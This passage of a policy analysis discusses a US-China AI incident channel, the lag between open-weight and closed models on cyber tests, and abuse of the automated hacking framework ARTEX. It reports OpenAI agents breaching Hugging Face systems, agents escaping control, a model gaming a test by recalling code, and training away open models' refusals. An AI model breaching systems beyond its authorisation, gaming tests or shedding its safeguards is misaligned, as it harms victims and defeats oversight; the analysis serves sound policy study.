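Beijing would also have had to decide whether to believe the explanation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on 21 July that his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A rival government would want evidence, and most of it came five weeks later, when OpenAI published a 37-page report and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.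 OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The kind of joint review that Godek and Elmgren propose would probably have to cover a longer period to satisfy Beijing.

### What a notice can do about proliferation

The channel is better suited to accidents like this one than to the spread of dangerous models. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights and, three months later, criminals use the model to shut down an American water company. If investigators can identify the model, Washington can tell Beijing, but doing so won't get back the copies people have already downloaded.

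Identifying the source would also be harder than it was in July. OpenAI eventually solved the Hugging Face case because it could examine its own systems. Nobody holds central records for an open-weight model that criminals run on rented computers. If the criminals have altered the model, investigators may not be able to identify the original, so Washington would not know whether to contact Beijing, an American company or the government of a third country.

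A notice can still help other potential victims. If American investigators found criminals using an automated hacking tool such as ARTEX against banks, they could send Beijing the technical traces it leaves. Chinese banks could then search for those traces before the criminals reached them. But Beijing would also learn what American investigators can detect, and a description of an unrepaired software flaw could help Chinese hackers as much as Chinese banks. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. Chan expects cooperation to start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

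A notice can also prompt a takedown if the source is in the recipient's territory. Police can trace the customers, payments and server of someone who sells access to an AI hacking service. In August 2026, China used American information to arrest makers of drug chemicals, which shows that such requests can succeed.

There is also a precedent in cybersecurity, where Barack Obama and Xi agreed in 2015 that their governments should respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The two leaders agreed on a hotline for problems with such requests. The regular talks meant to support this cooperation lapsed after 2017. Takedown requests depend on officials continuing to work together when relations are bad, which the 2015 arrangement did not ensure.

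Chinese experts seem interested in this kind of cooperation. Tsinghua CISS describes preventing misuse by non-state actors as perhaps the most promising area for the dialogue, and suggests starting with cyber risks and biological misuse. According to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), China's account of the September conversation between Trump and Xi also says that the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The list of agreed outcomes China later published omits this phrase.

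The channel may be most useful for preventing one government from blaming the other for something it did not do. Proliferation makes this mistake more likely. Today, an unusually sophisticated cyberattack is probably the work of one of a few governments. Once capable hacking models are widely available, a gang could carry out a similar attack, and a government that still assumed a state was responsible might retaliate against the wrong target. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make an AI-powered military crisis less likely from those that limit its consequences. The incident channel belongs mainly in the second group.

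AI can also mislead a government without attacking anything. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, but the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to a CNN investigation described in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). An AI incident channel would have helped little, because officials who believed the report saw no AI incident to notify anyone about. Beijing could have denied the claim over a military line if Washington had asked. The memorandum on military crisis communication that the two governments promised in September may therefore matter more for such cases.

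### Whether anyone would answer

Older hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record in sudden crises. The two presidents have had a line since 1998, and the defence ministries have had one since 2008. In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from Bill Clinton for about a week. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In 2021, Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained that when Americans used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused to speak to his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

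Analysts often attribute these silences to the Chinese system, in which an officer who answers the phone may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has decided on a position. Beijing may also refuse a call to show anger or to avoid suggesting that the matter is closed. More phone lines would solve neither problem.

Other contacts have worked better. In October 2020 and January 2021, the top American general, Mark Milley, reached his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, by phone and assured him that the United States was not about to attack. Godek and Elmgren are also encouraged by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from the two countries discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. China suspended these meetings in August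 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, but they resumed in 2024.

An AI notice could avoid some of these problems because it can be sent in writing, as messages on the 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline were. If American engineers sent Beijing a list of affected servers, Chinese engineers could use it even while their leaders refused to talk. So the hotline failures above are weaker evidence against routine technical notices than against last-minute calls between leaders.

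The harder problem is getting China to send notices of its own. On the Trivium China Podcast, the policy analyst Kendra Schaefer said Beijing's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI security incident. The comparison is worrying because China had a legal duty to report dangerous outbreaks under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. It still withheld the virus's genetic sequence for more than a week after government laboratories had decoded it, the Associated Press reported in 2020. The incident channel creates no comparable duty. Xi has called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, but China could build such systems for its own use without alerting Washington.

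Lonergan would judge the channel by a more modest standard. She argues that a confidence-building measure like this one could reduce the risk that rivals enter a conflict unintentionally, but that it is not arms control, since it has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. By that standard, a single timely explanation of an accident could justify the small cost of staffing the channel. She also warns that the rivalry between the two countries and the nature of AI create difficulties that the Cold War did not.

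The channel would be useful even if China did not use it. Most known incidents with escaped agents have come from American laboratories, so American notices alone would cover many of the cases that might alarm Beijing. Washington could begin by reporting the next accident that affects a Chinese network, without waiting for an agreed definition. Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* recommends unilateral steps of this kind because they might encourage the other side to reciprocate. American notices alone would help less with proliferation, because the most useful notices would often have to come from China, about tools and models developed there.

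Schaefer also thinks only a major security incident could make Beijing reconsider how it manages open-weight releases. If she is right about this and the secrecy, Washington might hear nothing through the channel and learn of the incident only when Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

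## Open-weight models and the limits of recall

A government can use the incident channel to report that criminals are using a published model, but it cannot recall the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can never again bar a customer, repair a filter or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute. A US-China agreement to restrict a dangerous open-weight model would therefore have to take effect before the model's release, and measurements of the capability lag suggest that the two governments would have only a few months to act.

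### What publication changes

Suppose a Chinese laboratory publishes a model's weights and discovers three days later that the model can help someone take over a power station's computers. By then, people in dozens of countries may have copies, so an order from Beijing to withdraw the model would change very little. The laboratory also couldn't tell American officials how many criminal groups were using it.

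Open-weight models keep their trained refusals when downloaded, but further training can weaken or remove them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, examined GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests. However, when requests stated no malicious purpose, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models used for comparison. CAISI tested only the version Z.ai published, and a user who had removed the refusals would have met even less resistance. Better refusal training would therefore stop some casual users but few determined ones.

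A published model can also become more dangerous after release. Researchers with small computing budgets have improved open models and adapted them to harmful biological and cyber tasks, Loke and Casper write in The Wire China. Attackers can also get more out of a model without changing its weights. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a UK AISI study of seven models, found that performance kept rising as the models used more computing power, with no plateau observed. A test before release can only measure what a model does with the agent frameworks and computing budgets available at the time, and somebody may run the same model five years later with much better tools.

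### How long the lag lasts

The capability lag determines how much time defenders have between an ability's first appearance and its free distribution. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for general ability. It also has a separate cyber score, summarised on its page *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro before evaluating GLM-5.2. UK AISI's July analysis covers only cyber abilities.

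| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best available, January to May | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months (similar to GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months (similar to Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026) |
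| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on simulated networks |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on one simulated network |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months depends on a lenient definition of catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag would have been six months.

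The gap in general ability between open and closed models may be even longer than six months. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Epoch's estimate also leaves out models with too few public results, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may deliver a degraded version.

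Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a programming test that CAISI built and kept out of developers' training data, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6.

UK AISI compared models on two tests. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for someone with more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

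These two results produce the institute's headline figure of 4 to 7 months, which fits the best open model better than open models in general. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far through the network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the leading cyber model even when it was new. The institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. Neither comparison covers biological weapons.

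The trend is unclear. UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap was closing. Epoch's figure for the general lag rose slightly over a similar period, from three months to four, and its cyber figure for October 2026 is at the upper end of the British range. Negotiators could reasonably plan on about half a year but should expect particular abilities to arrive earlier or later.

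### What the lag predicted for autumn 2026

Claude Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026. If the British estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag also held for this jump in ability, an open-weight model with similar skills should have appeared between August and November. UK AISI did not make this forecast, and it warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the sudden gains of that spring.

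The first sign came at the early end of the range. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published on 23 July and updated on 12 August, reports that Kimi K3 completed the network in one of ten attempts. The lag was therefore about three to four months, judged only by whether a model had ever completed the network.

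By other measures, Kimi K3 was still far behind. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. The most capable publicly available closed models completed the network in six or seven of ten attempts. The later steps are also harder, because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code. The leading American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

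The November evidence comes from Vals, a company that tests AI models. According to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, Vals built two simulated attacks. One started from a company's public website, and the other required breaking into one company to reach another. DeepSeek's open model completed 73 percent of the tasks on average, while OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 percent. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for a different OpenAI model, GPT-6-Sol.

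These results fit the forecast but do not confirm it. Vals used different networks from UK AISI and scored them differently. UK AISI's test also begins after the attacker has gained access to the network, whereas one of the Vals scenarios begins outside. Without a score for Mythos Preview on the two Vals networks, nobody can say whether DeepSeek had reached its level by November. Two scenarios are also a small sample, and weaker and stronger models can score similarly on a fairly easy test.

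Other tests of the newest Chinese models have produced widely different results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws planted in web applications and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent. Between them, they matched or beat all five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but the test included no model from Anthropic, and every model worked inside A Security's own agent framework. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen longer attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 seems to be among the best models at finding flaws in a web application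 but much weaker at completing a whole attack.

Even if a model fully matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, that would not show it could break into a well-run hospital. The test has no defenders, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and a path to the target that its designers built in. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. That is still worrying, since many clinics and town councils have such networks.

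This pace makes diplomacy difficult. An open-weight model had already completed the network once by the time the two governments published their summit texts in September. An agreement about the next jump in ability would have to be ready before the jump happens, or at least before the public release of the first closed model with that ability.

### Protections that work before release

Before a model's weights are published, a government or developer has four main options: testing the model, giving access in stages, leaving dangerous material out of its training data, and keeping the weights private.

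Testing can only give the developer a reason to stop, and the results become less reliable as better tools appear. They can also be misleading from the start. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code and found that the model had reconstructed some of the code from memory in about 80 percent of the successful runs it reviewed. A model that remembers the original code may spot the alteration without being good at finding unknown flaws. UK AISI, by contrast, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it does not yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

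Staged access means that trusted users get the model first. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, delaying publication of the weights by two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model during this time. Z.ai then published it under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change it with few restrictions. Publication ended the protection, although the partners could keep any repairs they had made by then.

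Developers can stage access to a closed model for longer. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, one to general models with safeguards suited to defensive work and the other to models trained specifically for security research. OpenAI can keep these conditions for as long as it keeps the weights private, and can exclude a partner who abuses its access. This arrangement is far more durable than a two-week delay, but it lets one company decide who counts as a defender.

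Developers can also try to produce a model that never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by existing methods applied after the main training.

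Filtering is the most promising protection for weights that a developer intends to publish, because it goes with every copy. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, so an agent with a search tool could find some of what the model lacks. The filtered models also had 6.9 billion parameters, or weights, whereas GLM-5.3 has 320 billion, and a larger model might piece together more of the missing information from harmless texts. Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks, because a model needs to understand software flaws to repair them, and removing this knowledge would make it a poor programmer.

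Keeping the weights private is the only one of the four measures that preserves every other option. Those options last until someone steals the weights or another developer publishes an equally capable model. The capability lag roughly measures that time. When one American laboratory withholds a model today, others publish a similar one after perhaps half a year. The delay could grow if Chinese developers also withheld their best models, but how much would depend on open-weight developers in other countries.

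### The case for open models

Some advantages of open models come from the same features that make them risky. UK AISI points out that users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to special tasks, and rely on them for years because no company can change or withdraw them. A hospital that builds its record system on an open model can keep using the model even if the supplier discontinues it. Some safety research, including part of UK AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

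Price matters too, especially for poorer countries and small firms. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost the British testers about $85 with the closed Claude models, at advertised prices. They put the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Lower prices are good for competition, but they also let criminals afford more attempts.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example of open-weight models helping defenders. The company turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after closed American models blocked its requests. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) points out that it would not have had this alternative if Washington had banned Chinese models. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, concludes more broadly that closed models are not inherently safer. Wei is a former correspondent for Chinese state television, but American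 specialists make similar arguments. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) warns that blocking models' cyber abilities also prevents security research, which gives attackers an advantage. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge doctoral student, told Hall that academics who study attacks have much more difficulty getting special access to closed models than those who study defence.

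Open models have also helped defenders outside emergencies. In the summer of 2026, the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open models to win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations, according to Metz in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI*. Experts in the article expect more cyberattacks soon but think better defences will balance the risks over time.

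That expectation assumes defenders can keep up. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A recent experiment supports Papadatos. Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Installing updates promptly would not have protected users, because the updates had not yet arrived.

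The Hugging Face case is also weaker evidence for unrestricted release than it first appears. The company needed a capable model that would examine malicious code, and a closed service could have provided one if its developer had approved the company beforehand. Programmes such as Daybreak could offer this access if they admitted more organisations, including foreign ones. Open models would still be useful to researchers whom nobody has approved.

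A developer that withholds a model and later finds it harmless can still publish it, having lost some months of benefits, but it cannot recall a published model that turns out to be dangerous. This supports delaying the few models that show alarming results in tests, while the rest could be published as before. It does not support a general ban, which would sacrifice most of the benefits of open models to stop a small fraction of them.

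### Open weights as a subject for the talks

Loke and Casper argue in The Wire China that open weights are a practical starting point for US-China cooperation, because researchers anywhere can check whether a model meets a standard. To check a promise about a closed Chinese model, American officials would need China's help to access it. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on servers it rented. China could examine American open models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma 4 in the same way.

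Officials in both countries have already begun such work separately. In 2025, China's internet regulator urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-linked think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. If the two governments compared such tests, each could repeat the other's on the same model file and discuss any differences in the results. Xi also has reasons to take the subject seriously. In a July 2026 speech at an AI conference in Shanghai, he called for encouraging open source and expressed concern about the pace of AI, The Wire China reported.

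The weakness of the argument is that outsiders can inspect the weights only after publication. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. If it had found that the model could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, both governments would have had excellent evidence but no way to act on it. Inspection also has technical limits. Inspectors cannot tell what a model can do by reading its billions of weights, so they have to test its behaviour. They may miss an ability that appears only with a better agent framework, or a backdoor, which is a hidden flaw that someone has built in to exploit later.

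Late inspection is still useful as a warning about the next model. Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.1 in April and GLM-5.2 in June, and announced GLM-5.3 in August. At that pace, if one version produced an alarming result, Beijing would have about two months to ask the company for more tests or a delay before the next. Washington could share the result through the dialogue, and Chinese experts could verify it by repeating the test.

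Preventing a dangerous release requires access to the model before its weights are published, and Kimi K3 shows that testers can sometimes get this access without a treaty. Moonshot offered the model as a service eleven days before its self-imposed deadline for publishing the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI released their findings on the seventh day. But the testers could run only some of their cyber evaluations because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and CAISI's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark. Moonshot also had no obligation to wait for the results or to change its plans because of them.

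The two governments could agree on a longer interval, fuller access for testers from both countries, and a list of results that would lead a developer to keep the weights private. The list would be the hardest to agree on. Loke and Casper warn that either side may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon, and Chinese companies would suspect this if American testers kept finding the companies' most successful models too dangerous to publish. Washington would also have to give Chinese testers the same early access to American open-weight models.

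Open weights would make such an agreement easier to trust. Once a developer published a model, both governments could repeat the earlier tests on the public file and see whether it behaved like the version they had examined. They could not check unpublished models, but those would not be spreading through open release. The subject would fit into the dialogue because the exchange of testing practices that Bessent promised in November concerns models before their release. To be useful for open weights, the exchange would have to cover when developers publish as well as how they test.

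## ARTEX and the spread of automated hacking tools

ARTEX is an agent framework with no model of its own, so testing models before release would not have caught it. A Chinese security engineer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then people had copied the code more than 12,000 times, and some of the largest known attacks came after the withdrawal.

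### What ARTEX automates

Many companies pay penetration testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. ARTEX is a framework that automates much of this work. The operator names a target and a goal in ordinary language, and the framework divides the goal into tasks for several agents. The agents use existing security tools to look for weaknesses, try to exploit them and record the results. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), conventional tools run a fixed series of checks, whereas ARTEX chooses its next step based on what it has already found.

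The main gain is speed. Adam Meyers of the American security company CrowdStrike says a person typing issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The agents are also easier to detect. Google's analysts say attackers who use such frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity", according to the news site Freedom Bunker (2026). An attack may well set off a hospital's alarms, but its staff have less time to react.

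According to an FBI alert on 13 November, ARTEX also lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on many targets at once (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The framework can spread more easily than a model because it is an ordinary program that needs no specialised chips if the model it uses runs elsewhere. Operators can also make it more capable without any work by its author, by connecting it to a better model when one appears.

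### Why withdrawing the original did not stop it

The Wall Street Journal identified the author as Li Puhua, who published under the name "Autumn-27". ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, says ARTEX began as a personal project by one of its engineers. The author has denied any part in the attacks.

The FBI dates the first misuse to August, within weeks of the code's publication. By the middle of that month, the person attacking South Korean banks had left files about the operation open to anyone on the internet, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026). CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, and ARTEX's developer closed the project the next day. By then, the code had been public for about ten weeks.

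The security company Datadog found that users had by then made more than 12,000 forks, or copies, of ARTEX on GitHub, where the author had published it. Deleting the original does not delete the forks or the copies on people's own computers. Many of these users were probably curious programmers or professional testers, so the number is a better measure of interest than of crime. Dozens of copies were still on code-sharing sites after the withdrawal, according to UA.News' *Over 800 exposed Artex systems found online*.

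Other developers have built on the code. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes a version called AntiFox that attackers used to search for passwords and enter cloud accounts. The FBI also mentions translated versions and a commercial edition, ARTEX PRO. UA.News reports that ARTEX's developers announced a closed version for paying customers. Chinese regulators can at least supervise a commercial seller more easily than they can supervise thousands of anonymous copies.

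According to the FBI's alert, over 1,600 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which operators direct the agents, were open to the internet in early November. Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted 1,465 computers with such consoles. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that about 650 of these were in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves roughly 815 that look like separate installations. Only 155 of the 1,465 also ran another tool that Censys classes as a threat, and some of the rest may belong to legitimate testers. Neither count includes consoles behind firewalls, where careful criminals would keep theirs.

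An export ban might have allowed Beijing to prevent ARTEX's publication. In October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, according to the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. If that rule had existed in July, ARTEX's author might have needed permission to put it on an American website. But TechRadar compares ARTEX to Cobalt Strike, a security-testing program that criminals have misused. A ban broad enough to cover both would take useful tools away from defenders.

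The two governments could also have worked together to remove copies of ARTEX, but this would have gained defenders little time. Washington could have asked Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to take down the forks while Beijing dealt with the author and with Chinese sites. There would have been fewer copies to find in August, but CrowdStrike did not publicly link ARTEX to the attacks until October. Even complete removal would have left attackers with alternatives such as CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework, which Censys found on 70 of the computers running ARTEX. Chinese-speaking attackers used CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

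### Spies and criminals with the same tool

The table lists campaigns for which investigators have published results. The figures come from The Vanguard USA, iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* and, for the last three rows, Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026).

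| Campaign | Probable operator | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise customers | Storm-0940, which Microsoft calls aligned with the Chinese state | Over 2,250 organisations | Successful sign-ins at over 300 |
| Ministries and companies in at least 14 countries | Vapor Panda, which CrowdStrike links to China | Over 200 organisations | About 140 compromised, nine with confirmed further activity |
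| South Korean banks | A Chinese speaker seeking money | Three banks | Data on about 67,000 people taken |
| Attacks by a South Korean gang | Seven suspects, whom police arrested | Over 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records taken, mostly with ARTEX |
| Unofficial iPhone app services | Unidentified criminal | 10 services | Over 300 signing certificates taken, three of them usable |
| Traders in game accounts | Unidentified criminal | 13 websites | Over 190,000 sets of login data taken, about 6,000 probably working |
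| Cryptocurrency payment services | Unidentified criminal | 292 targets | No money |

Reports disagree about whether the ConnectWise attack enabled access to the 2,250 organisations' systems or only involved attempts to sign in to them. ConnectWise sells software to companies that manage other firms' computers. The attackers stole the credentials that let its backup service enter customers' Microsoft 365 systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI described a compromise that enabled access to more than 2,250 "tenants", Microsoft's term for its customers' separate systems. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) reports the same passage as describing attempted sign-ins.

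In a blog post of 21 October, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), Microsoft said that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants" and that most of the targeting failed. The 2,250 figure is therefore the number of tenants targeted. The security firm Huntress first confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. A day later, it had seen activity from the attackers' address at almost 1,000, with more than 300 sign-ins succeeding. The true number may be higher because ConnectWise cannot see inside its customers' systems, as iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026) explains.

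CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by Vapor Panda inside nine organisations. Its larger figure of about 140 includes organisations where it had only moderate confidence that the attackers had got in. The group started using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after its author withdrew the tool, and reached more than 200 targets in 11 days from a single controller. CrowdStrike had never seen the group use AI tools for intrusions before.

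Criminals have had more uneven results. Check Point, an Israeli security company, could read the full databases of ten badly configured ARTEX consoles. It estimated that the operator who went after iPhone certificates spent only $700 to $1,500 on AI models. The cryptocurrency thief's agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 security findings but stole nothing. They sometimes mistook a routine server reply for a successful theft, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). At these prices a criminal can afford many failures, so the poor results are only slightly reassuring.

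The criminals also worked from several countries. Besides the South Korean gang, Microsoft has tracked a group in Cambodia that uses ARTEX against banks and other financial firms. An agreement between the United States and China would not give either government authority over these criminals.

### Stolen access to AI services

Some ARTEX users steal access to AI models. A company that builds a chatbot on a closed model receives an API key, a string of characters that identifies its account. Whoever steals the key can use the model at that company's expense. The AI developer still holds the weights but no longer knows who is using the model.

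Amazon discovered a campaign of this kind by running decoys that looked like AI services. ARTEX agents sent the decoys requests that contained records of the agents' operations. Between 3 October and 5 November, the agents searched for exposed AI applications, stole their keys, checked which ones worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys to get the computing they needed to find more, according to Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale*. The records list hundreds of targets, but Amazon could not verify the agents' claimed results on systems it could not see, as IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports.

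Other thieves sell such access. ETN's *Rikolliset myyvät pääsyä kaupallisiin kielimalleihin* reports that an operation Check Point calls Zerofot collected almost 3,000 working keys and logins from more than 1,700 machines in about seven weeks. Attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software are also rising quickly. Amazon's decoys recorded about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). These figures don't show how often attackers break into real systems.

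Stolen access to a model is easier to cut off than published weights because the developer can cancel the key. The account's safeguards also still apply, so the model may refuse the thief's requests. Cooperation between the US and China could be simple in these cases. If Chinese police seized a server holding stolen OpenAI keys, they could send the keys to US officials, and OpenAI could cancel them that day.

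But Beijing may have little reason to look for such servers. Amazon suspects, with moderate confidence, that several groups linked to China were behind the activity it saw. The records include sample instructions for the agents to avoid targets in mainland China, so Chinese companies were less likely to be victims.

### Whether the attacks come from Chinese models

According to Freedom Bunker, Bessent told CNBC in November that all AI attacks were coming from Chinese models. On 12 November he had said that Iran used a Chinese model in a cyberattack that knocked out refrigeration in French supermarkets. He offered no evidence that the model was Chinese, and Chinese state media denied it.

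The claim about AI attacks is wrong if taken literally. The attacker of the South Korean banks mainly used a DeepSeek model but also ran two American tools, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and xAI's Grok. ETN reports that Gambit Security documented a case in which an associate of the ransomware gang The Gentlemen used Claude Code against at least six organisations. OpenAI's own agents carried out the Hugging Face breach.

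In other cases, investigators have not disclosed which model the attacker used. Early in 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal with limited skills used at least two commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in 55 countries. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026) notes that Amazon did not name the services.

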